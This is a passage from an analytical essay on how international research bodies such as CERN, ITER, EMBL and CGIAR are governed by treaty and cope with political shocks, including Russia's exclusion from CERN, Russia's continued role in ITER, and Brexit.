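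The United States tried to build a larger collider, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, as a national project, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls how sad American physicists were a few years later. One comparison can't prove that a treaty makes the difference, but no single parliament could have cancelled the LHC, and a CERN member that wants to leave must give notice and keep paying until the end of the following financial year.

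The World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN, has affected far more people than the Higgs boson. A laboratory whose users had to share documents between hundreds of institutes was a likely place to invent it, but a large national laboratory might have produced it too. Evidence of CERN's broader economic value is weaker. AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN's socio-economic contributions as a global research hub* summarises a study in which 95 per cent of 982 people formerly at CERN said that the laboratory had helped their careers, though those with good memories of CERN were probably more likely to answer.

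CERN also kept physicists from the two sides of the Cold War in contact. In 1957 it began working with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow. It formalised its ties with Russian institutes ten years later, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). These links outlasted the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Russian partners later supplied brass parts for CMS, the LHC's other general-purpose detector. The brass came from more than a million shell casings that the Soviet Navy had stored since the Second World War.

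Little of this contact came through membership. Yugoslavia was a founding member but left in 1961, and Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary joined only in 1991 and 1992. Physicists in the Soviet bloc worked with CERN under cooperation agreements, which lasted because both sides wanted them to. The Cold War record is therefore good evidence that scientists can cooperate across a political divide, though only weak evidence that CERN's treaty protected them.

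### Where it has fallen short

CERN depends heavily on one machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Of the roughly 3,700 doctoral students in CERN's experiments at the end of 2025, 89 per cent worked on the LHC. The collider's latest run was due to end on 29 June 2026, before a four-year upgrade. CERN's smaller accelerators support plenty of other research, including on antimatter and radioactive isotopes, but could not occupy most of these students if the LHC shut down permanently.

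The LHC's planned successor, the Future Circular Collider, shows how slowly CERN makes decisions. CERN began updating its scientific strategy in March 2024, adopted the collider as its preferred next project in May 2026, and its Council hopes to reach a final decision by 2028. Digging could then begin around 2033 and the machine could start in 2046, according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*. The LHC is due to finish in 2041, so CERN would have no large collider for about five years even without delays. This timetable is tolerable in particle physics because the questions will still be there, but it would be too slow to be useful for research on AI models that their developers replace within months.

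The collider's first phase would cost about 15 billion francs. The member states' ordinary contributions should cover half. CERN hopes for three billion euros from the European Union, and private donors have promised 860 million, which would still leave a gap of roughly four billion francs. Germany supports the collider in principle but objects to using the EU's long-term budget for it. The British government wants to cut its particle physics programmes by 30 per cent. CERN could save about 15 per cent by building a reduced version with two detectors instead of four. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that CERN still faced difficult negotiations over the money in October 2026.

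Starting a programme at CERN takes the votes of two thirds of all members, now 17 of 25, but the Convention lets each state choose its programmes and charges it only for those. On paper, an outvoted member could decline to pay for the proposed collider and remain in CERN, as long as it took part in some of the basic programme. Even after a Council vote, people who live above the planned 91-kilometre tunnel could hinder the project. Swiss and French associations are campaigning against its electricity use and the eight million cubic metres of rock that would be excavated, and one Geneva resident has not ruled out going to the European Court of Human Rights.

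### How cooperation with Russia ended

Russia was an observer at CERN when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Council had granted it this status for its contributions to the LHC. Observers can attend Council sessions but can't vote. Ukraine had been an associate member since 2016. On 2 March, all of CERN's then 23 member states voted for a UN resolution deploring the invasion, so they already agreed on what had happened.

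At an extraordinary session on 8 March, the Council suspended Russia's observer status, ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions and promised support for Ukrainian scientists (CERN, 2022). It also said that CERN would comply with all applicable international sanctions.

On 25 March the Council went further. It withdrew CERN's scientists from committees in Russia and in Belarus, which had helped the invasion, and stopped CERN from giving contracts to newcomers from either country's institutes. It also praised CERN's management, which by then had in effect stopped all exchanges of money, materials and personnel with both countries. *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (European Physical Society, 2022) lists similar measures against JINR, which lost its observer status.

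Existing work was harder to deal with. In March the Council had planned to decide in June whether to suspend the cooperation agreements. Instead, in CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), adopted on 16 June, the Council declared that it intended to end the agreement with Russia on its expiry in late 2024. Russian physicists who were already involved could therefore continue for almost two and a half years while colleagues learned to take over their work. The collaborations that run the experiments, which manage their own affairs, had a separate dispute about publications and decided in spring 2023 to leave the names of Russian institutes off their author lists.

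The final decision came on 15 December 2023. CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. Scientists of either nationality who worked for institutes in other countries could stay.

CERN does not publish how its members vote. Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, a republished investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant, repeats a report by The Geneva Observer that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained in the December vote. If that is right, no more than 17 of the 23 members voted in favour. The June 2022 resolution needed 16 votes, and if the same threshold applied in December, two more abstentions would have defeated the decision. Switzerland's abstention is notable because it is a host country. It did not need to refuse anyone entry, however, since scientists who lost their connection with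 CERN also lost their visas.

### Who lost their places, and who paid

Estimates of how many people the decision affected vary with the date and probably with whether they include JINR. Shortly after the invasion, The Independent reported that nearly 7 per cent of CERN's roughly 18,000 researchers had links to Russian institutions, which would be about 1,200 people. Physics Today gives about 1,000, several hundred of them from JINR. CERN (2024) counted 779 users from institutes in Russia at the end of 2023. By September 2024, fewer than 500 people who would have to stop remained, according to a CERN spokesman in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). About fifteen Belarusians had already lost access.

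About 90 scientists found jobs at institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN gave priority to those who were essential to an accelerator or experiment and helped others who could not safely return, some of whom had signed statements against their government. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research and computing, said that a few cases would have been "a personal tragedy". The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year so that they could finish their theses.

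The financial loss was small by CERN's standards. Russia had been due to pay about 2.3 million francs a year, which was 4.5 per cent of the running costs of the LHC experiments and equal to about 0.2 per cent of what the member states pay CERN annually. The member states agreed to cover this amount. Russia had also promised equipment for the upgrade of the accelerator and its detectors, worth 40 million francs according to Dawn and 50 million according to Physics Today. CERN said it would fill this gap without delaying the upgrade.

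Ukraine also needed help with its payments, so the Council waived the country's 2025 contribution, and the member states covered the one million francs in proportion to their shares. The same arrangement could hardly replace Germany's contribution to the yearly running costs, which is more than a hundred times what Russia's was.

Expertise was harder to replace than money. Russian institutes had helped to design, build and operate ATLAS and analyse its data, and the collaboration had to transfer their tasks to others. Mnich thought this had succeeded in most cases, but there might be "exceptions where science will suffer". The two and a half years' warning probably did much to limit the damage.

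Physicists who stayed at Russian institutes lost their posts in the experiments and their access to unpublished data, and their institutes could no longer supply equipment. They can still read the results, because CERN's duty to publish doesn't depend on the reader's nationality.

### Why the break was legally easy

Russia had never been a member state, so the Council did not have to expel it or find that it had breached the Convention. The Council had granted Russia observer status by a two-thirds vote under its own rules of procedure and could suspend that status by the same majority. The 2019 cooperation agreement ran for five years and would renew automatically for another five unless either side gave written notice at least six months before the renewal date. CERN did not have to give a reason for ending it.

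Expelling a member would have been more difficult. Article XIII allows two thirds of all members to remove a state that "fails to fulfil its obligations under this Convention", a much easier threshold to meet than the unanimous vote SKAO requires. But the ban on military work applies to CERN's own activities, and no article requires members to keep the peace with each other. If Russia had been a member and had paid its contributions, it could have argued that it had fulfilled every obligation, and another member that disagreed with that reading could have taken the dispute to the International Court of Justice. The Council might have won, but the process would have been slower and riskier than letting an agreement run out.

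Elena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, argued in January 2026 that CERN's break with Russian state institutions shows that the main obstacle is a lack of political will, not law, and that Europe could exclude Russia from the fusion project ITER as well. She is right that CERN's members had to want the break, and some evidently did not. But political will was enough at CERN partly because there were few legal obstacles. At ITER, Russia is a full member and the rules do not allow expulsion, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*.

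### The agreement with Dubna

The Council dealt with JINR's agreement with CERN later because it was separate and ran until January 2025, as CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022) explained. On 20 June 2024 the Council declined to end the agreement. T-invariant reported that 13 of the 23 members voted for termination, three short of the number needed, and that a similar attempt had failed in March, when Germany's abstention was decisive. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reported that many states had abstained in June and that only Hungary had clearly opposed termination. Hungary's representative on the Council, László Lengyel, said that the vote was not political and that the collaboration worked well.

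CERN officially treats JINR differently because JINR is an international organisation. It has 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and is legally separate from the Russian state. This may have persuaded some governments to abstain, but the agreement survived because of the renewal clause and the voting rule. CERN's cooperation agreements normally continue unless someone ends them, and ending this one required the votes of two thirds of all members. Under SKAO's method of counting, which ignores abstentions, the 13 votes to end it would have been enough against Hungary's one.

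JINR can continue its existing projects with CERN but can't start new ones, and only scientists who were already involved may take part. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the restrictions of March 2022 still apply. Because newcomers can't join, the collaboration will shrink as people retire.

Critics regard JINR's international status as a formality. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, pointed out that nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia. She also found that it works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for acquiring, or trying to acquire, items for the Russian military. A week before the vote, President Putin visited Dubna with Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, and afterwards linked joint work by science and industry to the country's security. Borys Grynyov,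 Ukraine's representative on the CERN Council, called the agreement a back door for Russian spies. CERN replied that its research was peaceful and open. That is a good answer for published results, but it is less convincing for practical skills in electronics, detectors and computing, which people acquire by working in a laboratory and which can have military uses.

Physicists who opposed the break with Russia often shared the worry about military work but expected exclusion to make the problem worse. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, warned that young Russians without access to CERN might turn to China or put their skills to military use. Hannes Jung, another Hamburg physicist, helped found the Science4Peace Forum after the invasion and sees JINR as a channel worth keeping open. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting US scientific cooperation with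 the Soviet Union and then its successor states, took the other side. He tells those who cite the Cold War that this is "a hot war", and thinks relations will resume after it ends.

Sher's distinction is too simple, since the Soviet Union fought a hot war in Afghanistan while its physicists worked with CERN. A stronger reason for treating the war in Ukraine differently is that Ukraine is an associate member of CERN, and Ukrainian scientists would have had to share experiments with institutes that publicly supported the invasion. The opponents' prediction about young physicists is plausible, but they have offered little evidence for it.

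They can, however, point to how some powerful Russians reacted. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre, and has influence with Putin, called the return of Russian specialists from CERN a "gift". He also forbade his staff, and those of the institutes under him, to seek an affiliation with JINR that would let them continue at CERN. CERN's ban on newcomers would have kept most of them out anyway, but because of his order the agreement could not serve as neutral ground even for people CERN might have accepted.

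Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general, has said that he doesn't know whether or when Russia might return. Russia's old agreement would have continued by default, but under the Convention a new one needs the votes of two thirds of all members. Abstentions would therefore count against Russia, although the same voting rule kept JINR's agreement in force.

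## ITER: a fusion reactor built by seven members, Russia among them

CERN could end its cooperation with Russia by letting an agreement expire. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, cannot do the same because Russia is one of its seven founding members. ITER is also a harder test of a founding treaty because the European Union, which hosts the project and pays the largest share of its cost, has imposed sanctions on Russia.

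Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped steel chamber in which magnets keep an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, away from the walls. The goal is to produce 500 megawatts of heat from a plasma that takes 50 megawatts to heat, for 400 seconds at a time, according to IFPiLM, a Polish plasma physics institute. Only one known experiment, which used lasers rather than magnets, has released more fusion energy than it took to start the reaction, according to *Nuclear fusion* (Evroux, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

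### The ITER Agreement

The members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. They signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* in Paris in November 2006, and it took effect on 24 October 2007. The reactor is in France, but France has no seat of its own on the Council. Euratom represents France there and has the duties of the host.

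Europe pays 45.5 per cent of the construction costs and each of the other six members pays 9.1 per cent, according to Evroux. Once the reactor is running, Europe's share will fall to 34 per cent. Japan and the United States will then pay 13 per cent each, and the other four 10 per cent each.

The full text of the treaty accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The treaty requires the Council to agree unanimously on the total budget, the division of costs, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. On most other questions the members seek consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted by contributions. ITER's immunities mostly prevent French tax offices and civil courts from holding up the project, but it must still obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation and the environment,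 so France's nuclear regulator can delay it.

Know-how is the main thing members get for their money. When a member's laboratory or factory invents something while working for ITER, it may own the invention, but the member must license it free to all the others for publicly funded fusion research. The others can also get a licence for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as any outsider gets. The main exception is trade secrets that a company already had. ITER can use these to build and repair the reactor, but the other members are promised only "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished part. A member that pays 9 per cent still has a right to nearly everything the project produces, and it keeps its licences if it leaves.

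Export controls limit this right. No member has to transfer material, equipment or technology if its export laws forbid it, so a government that bans exports of a technology to Russia can withhold it from Russian engineers without breaching the treaty. If members disagree about what the treaty means, they must consult each other and can then ask the chair of the Council to mediate. Arbitration happens only if both sides agree to it, whereas Spain and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory can each force the other into arbitration.

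Any member except Euratom has been free to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017, ten years after the treaty took effect. Its membership then ends at the end of the following financial year. It still owes its whole contribution to construction, so leaving during construction would save it very little. If it leaves once the reactor is running, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling it. The treaty has no article that allows members to expel another member.

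### How France got the reactor

By the end of 2003 the choice of site had narrowed to Cadarache, in Provence, and Rokkasho, in northern Japan. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while Russia and China supported Europe. Ministers met in Washington that December and failed to agree. The deadlock lasted until the parties chose Cadarache at a meeting in Moscow on 28 June 2005.

Japan received substantial concessions for giving way. It got a fifth of the staff posts while paying about a tenth of the costs, and Europe agreed to place some of its own manufacturing contracts with Japanese firms. Europe also promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general, and the first two holders of the post were Japanese. It agreed to help pay for the Broader Approach, a separate fusion research programme in Japan. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency in Barcelona that handles Europe's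 part of ITER, still delivers Europe's contribution to that programme, according to the European Commission.

The bargain worked because a fusion programme has many things to share out besides the site. Posts, contracts and a second set of laboratories were valuable enough for Japan to accept losing the site. Europe also had to give up money and some control over its own contracts before construction began.

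### From an Italian factory to the reactor pit

Each member has a domestic agency, which orders components from the member's own industry and delivers them to ITER. Most members wanted to help make the difficult systems, so they divided these among themselves instead of giving each country one complete system. Russia, Europe, the United States, Japan, China and South Korea all make parts of the magnet system, according to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which draws on a report in The Economist. Russia, Japan and Europe share the exhaust system, and India and the United States share the cooling system. Michel Claessens, who used to run ITER's communications, says that each country insisted on making critical components, which made the division of labour worse than it needed to be.

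ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the plasma, consists of nine sectors, of which South Korea made four and Europe five. The last of these, sector 2, took sixteen years to make, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Fusion for Energy coordinated the work with a group made up of Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto, which made four segments in the Italian towns of Monfalcone and Chieti and welded them together. The five European sectors took more than two million hours of work and 750 kilometres of welds.

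Sector 2 left the port of Monfalcone in mid-September 2026, and on 5 October ITER's staff and contractors gathered around it at Cadarache. The treaty makes Europe responsible for moving components from the port of Marseille to the site, including any changes to roads and bridges that the heaviest loads require.

Before each of the nine sectors goes into the reactor, workers fit it with thermal shield panels, which keep heat away from the cold magnets, and with two magnet coils of about 310 tonnes each. A crane then lowers the assembled module into the pit, where it has to stand within millimetres of its intended position. The sixth module weighed about 1,100 tonnes and took 30 hours to lift in July 2026. The seventh went in on 25 and 26 November, between two modules already in place, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9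 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Sector 2 should follow by mid-2027, and ITER can then weld the nine sectors into a ring.

A fault in one part can stop work on all the others. At the end of 2021, tests found a leak in the thermal shield, which engineers traced to cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in its cooling pipes. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and removed a module that was already in the pit. The edges of the sectors also needed correcting so that the sectors would fit together for welding. That took three years and ended in 2026.

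ITER's Council can reassign a component only with the consent of the members concerned, whereas a company that bought all its own parts could change supplier. Governments also have reason to protect factories they have paid to equip. The same arrangement discourages members from leaving. A country that withdrew would lose its influence over a machine that contains its own parts, and the others would have to build whatever it hadn't delivered. Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general, told The Economist that no member's contribution is indispensable but that finding replacements could cause delays, Antena 3 reports. A member's influence over the project should therefore weaken as it delivers its share, because the others no longer depend on it for those parts.

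### The cost and the 2024 plan

ITER was originally due to be finished in 2016. A plan adopted that year moved the first plasma to 2025 and operation with deuterium and tritium to 2035. These two forms of hydrogen fuse most easily, and ITER needs both to reach its planned 500 megawatts.

In June 2024 Barabaschi presented another plan, Baseline 2024. It cancelled the first plasma planned for 2025, which he called "really rather symbolic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. Research is now due to begin in 2034 with a more complete machine. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, ITER argues that the two starting dates are not comparable, because the old plan began with a brief test at 100 kiloamperes and the new one begins with operation at 15 megaamperes. That is reasonable, but the dates for deuterium-tritium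 operation are comparable, and that stage was delayed from 2035 to 2039.

Only part of this delay comes from in-kind contributions. In a presentation, Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, blames late deliveries, such as that of the vacuum vessel, and quality defects, but also the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". ITER also decided to make the inner wall of tungsten instead of beryllium, which according to NEI Magazine added a lot to immediate costs but should save money later.

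Barabaschi put the extra cost of the new plan at €5 billion. Evroux estimates the total construction cost at €18 billion to €22 billion. The US Congressional Research Service estimates it at $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars, up from $18 billion, according to Antena 3. The estimates differ partly because no single member pays the whole bill. Each member gets credit for the agreed value of a component but pays its own manufacturers, in its own currency, whatever the component actually costs. This protects members from each other's overruns, but makes it hard for any parliament to find out what the reactor costs.

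The treaty requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor of ITER's management every two years. In the best-known assessment, from 2013, a team led by William Madia, a former director of American national laboratories, severely criticised the management. The team found friction between the central organisation and the domestic agencies, and urged the Council to replace the director-general sooner than planned. Bernard Bigot took over as director-general in 2015. His successor, Barabaschi, announced another large reorganisation along with the 2024 plan, so Bigot's reforms had evidently not solved all the problems.

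The project has done better since. In November 2025 the Council noted that ITER was somewhat ahead of schedule and spending less than planned, according to ITER (2025). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that the sixth module went in almost six months early. These comparisons make ITER's progress look slightly better than it is, because the plan they use had just added four years to the schedule. Private companies may also overtake ITER. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American start-up, expects its first plasma by 2027.

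### Russia stays

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev promoted the idea of ITER during the Cold War, according to a Science|Business article published soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The article reported that Russia could not be excluded from the project but that Europe might limit Russia's role.

The limits have been hard to see. In November 2022, more than eight months into the war, a ship left St Petersburg with a large Russian-made ring magnet for the reactor. AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea': chief* (2024) reported that Barabaschi visited Russia in October 2024 and said the project would continue despite a "rough sea". In February 2026 Alexey Likhachev, head of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, said that it was still supplying equipment and that nobody questioned Russia's participation, www1.ru (2026) reported. He has an interest in saying so, but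 ITER reported that its members reaffirmed their commitment to the project at the June 2026 Council meeting.

Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026), which the Armenian site mitk.am published in translation, gives the most detailed account of Russia's contribution. Russia supplies a ring magnet called PF1, which helps to shape the plasma, and gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with high-frequency waves. It also provides equipment that protects the magnets' power supply, and the upper ports of the vacuum vessel. Antena 3 also lists parts of the exhaust system and panels that absorb neutrons.

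ITER's contacts with Russia have even grown. In June 2026 ITER signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, whose head had welcomed the break with CERN. The agreement covers the exchange of scientific information, research programmes and training. Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, visited the site with a large delegation in July.

ITER has said little about how it deals with sanctions. Its spokesman told Euronews that it complies with all relevant laws and regulations. Antena 3 reports that the invasion brought more bureaucracy, which suggests that deliveries need extra checks or permits. In-kind contributions probably make payments easier, because Rosatom can pay a Russian factory in roubles and send the finished part abroad instead of money. Russia also owes some cash, and those payments are more exposed to financial sanctions.

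### How the European Union defends the arrangement

In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission how it planned to end Russia's participation. They pointed out that the Commission's plan to stop relying on Russian nuclear energy was "silent on fusion energy", according to Leave Russia, a campaign site. Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, replied that ITER's rules let members leave but provide no way to remove them. He also said that Moscow's influence was "minimised", according to Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*. That claim is difficult to reconcile with the treaty, under which Russia can veto the total budget and the choice of director-general.

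The Commission has not changed its position. Jørgensen visited Cadarache on 7 September 2026 and called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe", according to ITER's *European Commission visit*. An EU Council document from July 2026, which Euronews had seen, called for continued cooperation with ITER and its partners without mentioning Russia. Andrea Wechsler, one of the three members of parliament, was not satisfied and asked for a security review of Russia's role and a plan to prevent new technological dependence, though she doesn't want to isolate Russian researchers. Lapenko (2026), in *The unpeaceful atom*, calls the belief that large scientific projects can be separate from politics an illusion.

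Jørgensen is right about the treaty, but the general law of treaties gives the other members slightly more scope than his answer suggests. If a state commits a material breach of a treaty, the other parties can end the treaty with that state by unanimous agreement. For ITER, that would require the consent of China and India. Russia has also kept delivering its components, and its invasion of Ukraine breached the UN Charter, not the ITER Agreement.

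Europe could also have taken weaker measures, such as using the export-control clause to restrict what Russian engineers receive, or opposing in the Council any new agreements with Russian institutes. Its vote there carries the most weight, but it probably can't veto such agreements, because the treaty requires unanimity for cooperation with institutions outside the membership but not for work with the members' own research programmes. The lack of an expulsion clause explains why Russia is still a member, but not why ITER made an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute. Europe may have accepted that agreement because it has spent billions on ITER and doesn't want to endanger the project. CERN's members, by contrast, could replace Russia's money and most of its work at a modest price.

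ITER is encouraging evidence that a laboratory can outlast a dispute between its members. Membership, equipment and scientific exchange all continued, even though Russia and the host were on opposite sides. It is weaker evidence that the treaty alone held the project together, because the members also depended on one another's parts. Sehila González de Vicente, of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, expects fusion cooperation to shift towards trusted allies as countries and companies protect technology they hope to sell. If she is right, ITER may be open partly because it started long before fusion looked like a business.

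### American payments, and the end of the treaty

Members may also interrupt their contributions for reasons other than war. The United States left ITER's design phase in 1999 and rejoined the project in 2003. Congress then removed nearly all of the US contribution from the 2008 budget, only months after the treaty took effect. According to Evroux, the American government spent the equivalent of €681 million on its fusion science programme in 2025, of which 21 per cent, or about €143 million, went to ITER. Congress decides on this money year by year.

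The treaty gives the other members few ways to respond if one stops paying. No article in it takes away the vote of a member in arrears, so the rules that protect Russia would also protect an American government that stopped paying. According to a European Commission paper on the negotiations, the United States was also not among the six parties that adopted a separate agreement on ITER's privileges and immunities. In America, ITER and its staff must rely on a short article in the main treaty, which promises only the immunities "necessary" for their work.

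A harder test may come when the 35-year treaty expires in October 2042. The treaty reserves its last five years for shutting the reactor down, unless France agrees to a shorter period, so shutdown would have to begin in 2037, two years before the first deuterium-tritium operation is scheduled. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by October 2036. Every member, including Russia and the United States, will therefore have a veto at a time when they have spent most of the money but the most important experiments have not begun.

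## EMBL and CGIAR: research spread over sites in many countries

CERN and ITER each depend on one very large machine, so their scientists have to work where the machine is. Molecular biology and agricultural research rarely have that constraint, and each has an international organisation that works in many countries. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) is one treaty organisation with six sites, and CGIAR is a network of legally separate centres. Since 2012, a civil war has driven one CGIAR centre out of its headquarters, and the United States has abruptly cut its support for CGIAR's research. In the same period Britain, which hosts an EMBL site, has left the European Union.

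### One laboratory on six sites

Nine European states and Israel founded EMBL. They took CERN as their model and wanted to restore some balance in a field that the United States then dominated, according to *EMBL*, a page by the Portuguese science agency FCT. They concluded the founding treaty in Geneva in May 1973, according to the United Nations treaty series. EMBL reports that it now has nearly thirty member states and that more than 1,700 people from over 80 countries work at its sites in Heidelberg, Hamburg, Grenoble, Hinxton, Rome and Barcelona.

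EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012) directs the laboratory towards work "not normally or easily carried out in national institutions" and requires it to make its results generally available. The treaty names only one location, Heidelberg. Moving the headquarters would require an amendment accepted by every member, but opening a site elsewhere requires only a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Each host signs its own agreement, so EMBL can open a site in another country without renegotiating its founding treaty.

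Two of EMBL's sites are beside machines that it could hardly have afforded to build. The Hamburg site is on the campus of DESY, the German national accelerator laboratory, whose storage rings produce X-rays intense enough to reveal the shape of a protein. The Grenoble site is beside the European Synchrotron, which also produces X-rays, and the Institut Laue-Langevin, which produces neutrons. EMBL's British site, the European Bioinformatics Institute, is on the Wellcome Genome Campus at Hinxton, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Statement on Brexit*. The Sanger Institute, on the same campus, sequences large quantities of DNA, producing the kind of data that EMBL stores there.

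This arrangement saves money, but it makes EMBL dependent on DESY's X-ray source, which EMBL's immunities don't cover because they protect only its own premises and staff. If Germany barred citizens of a member state from DESY, EMBL scientists from that state might keep their offices but lose access to the X-rays.

A single director-general hires and dismisses staff at all six EMBL sites, though the Council must approve senior appointments. Members pay assessed contributions into one budget, on a scale that the Council sets every three years based on national income. Two thirds of the members voting must approve the budget, and they must also provide two thirds of the contributions. The second requirement doesn't apply if all but one of the members voting are in favour, so a large payer can't block the budget alone. A member can give extra money, for instance for a site on its own territory,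 unless two thirds of those voting decide that the gift is inconsistent with EMBL's purposes.

EMBL's members have more power than ITER's over a member that stops paying. A member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions, and two thirds of all members can expel a state that does not meet its obligations. A member can leave only after a minimum period of membership, which the Council sets unanimously, and its withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after it gives notice. These rules let the director-general predict EMBL's income fairly reliably.

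EMBL's most useful products are probably its public databases. The Hinxton site stores DNA sequences, protein sequences and protein structures that anyone can use for free. With Google DeepMind, it also publishes the AlphaFold database of predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. American and Japanese institutes hold the same DNA sequences and exchange new ones with Hinxton every day, so no single government could make the DNA collection unavailable.

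In the early 1980s, Jacques Dubochet's group in Heidelberg worked out how to freeze water too quickly for crystals to form. Electron microscopes could then picture proteins in nearly their natural state, and Dubochet shared the 2017 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A national institute could have made the same discovery, so the databases are a better argument for an international laboratory, because scientists everywhere have to trust whoever keeps them.

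### What Brexit changed at Hinxton

Britain voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016. The next day the directors of the European Bioinformatics Institute said that the result had no direct impact on EMBL, which had always had members outside the EU, such as Israel and Switzerland (EMBL-EBI 2016). EMBL has no formal link to the EU, and Britain had joined it as a founding member under a separate treaty, so Britain kept its seat and vote and still had to pay its contributions.

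In the week after the vote, EMBL told staff that its agreements with the host countries still allowed citizens of any country to work at any site. This was a considerable advantage over a British university, whose European recruits had relied on the EU's rules on free movement.

EU research grants were less certain. In 2016, before the terms of Britain's exit were known, EMBL said it remained eligible for these grants, including at Hinxton, because the referendum did not affect its own relationship with the EU. The European Commission had earlier decided to sign an administrative arrangement with EMBL of the same type as one it signed with CERN in 1994, according to CORDIS's *Commission to sign an administrative arrangement with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory*.

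Britain and the EU later disagreed over British membership of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Stone (2023), in *UK facing science ‘brain drain’ while locked out of EU Horizon scheme*, reported that in August 2023 British laboratories were still outside the programme and were finding it harder to recruit. The two sides reached an agreement soon afterwards. Heard and Birney, then EMBL's director-general and her deputy, applauded it and predicted a significant boost to science.

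EMBL's separate status probably protected Hinxton from the worst of this dispute. Any loss more likely came through its partners, since much European research money goes to groups of institutes that apply together, and British universities were Hinxton's obvious partners.

Brexit was a fairly gentle test, because neither the British government nor the EU wanted to close the institute or had anything to gain from obstructing it. But it does show the value of keeping memberships separate. Britain had taken part in the ITER reactor project only through Euratom, so its participation ended when it left Euratom along with the EU. It was a member of EMBL in its own right, so leaving the EU did not affect that membership.

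### CGIAR's separate centres

CGIAR began in 1971 as an informal partnership of governments, foundations and international organisations to fund agricultural research for poor countries. Four centres already existed, and the network later grew to fifteen. In 2023 it had more than 9,000 staff in 89 countries and a research portfolio of over $900 million a year, according to the *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023), which CGIAR commissioned from the consultancy Morrow Sodali.

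Each centre has its own board, constitution and host-country agreements, according to CGIAR's framework document. The rice institute is in the Philippines, the maize and wheat centre in Mexico, the potato centre in Peru and the livestock institute in Kenya and Ethiopia. Host governments recognise the centres as international organisations and exempt them from tax, and some also provide offices, laboratories and gene banks, which store seeds and other plant material. Nobody puts a price on most of this help, so it gets less attention than money does. One member of CGIAR's System Council calculated that a host's support for its centre over the years exceeded the contributions of many big funders, even without counting the tax exemptions.

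CGIAR's funders decide how much to give, whereas EMBL's members owe a fixed share. Five funders provided 45 per cent of CGIAR's $812 million in 2017, and low- and middle-income countries together provided 8.5 per cent. Donors have also attached more conditions over time. About 80 per cent of the money came without conditions in 1971 and half in 2000, but very little has since 2010. These figures come from *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure what the network has achieved.

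### What the research was worth

Alston and colleagues used three methods to estimate that CGIAR's research has returned about ten dollars for every dollar spent. This benefit-cost ratio is the total benefits divided by the total costs, with both adjusted for when they occurred.

They began with published studies of CGIAR research and of public agricultural research in developing countries. Many of these gave an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a project's benefits would just repay its costs, so the economists converted the results into comparable benefit-cost ratios. The median ratio was about 10 for both CGIAR and the national programmes.

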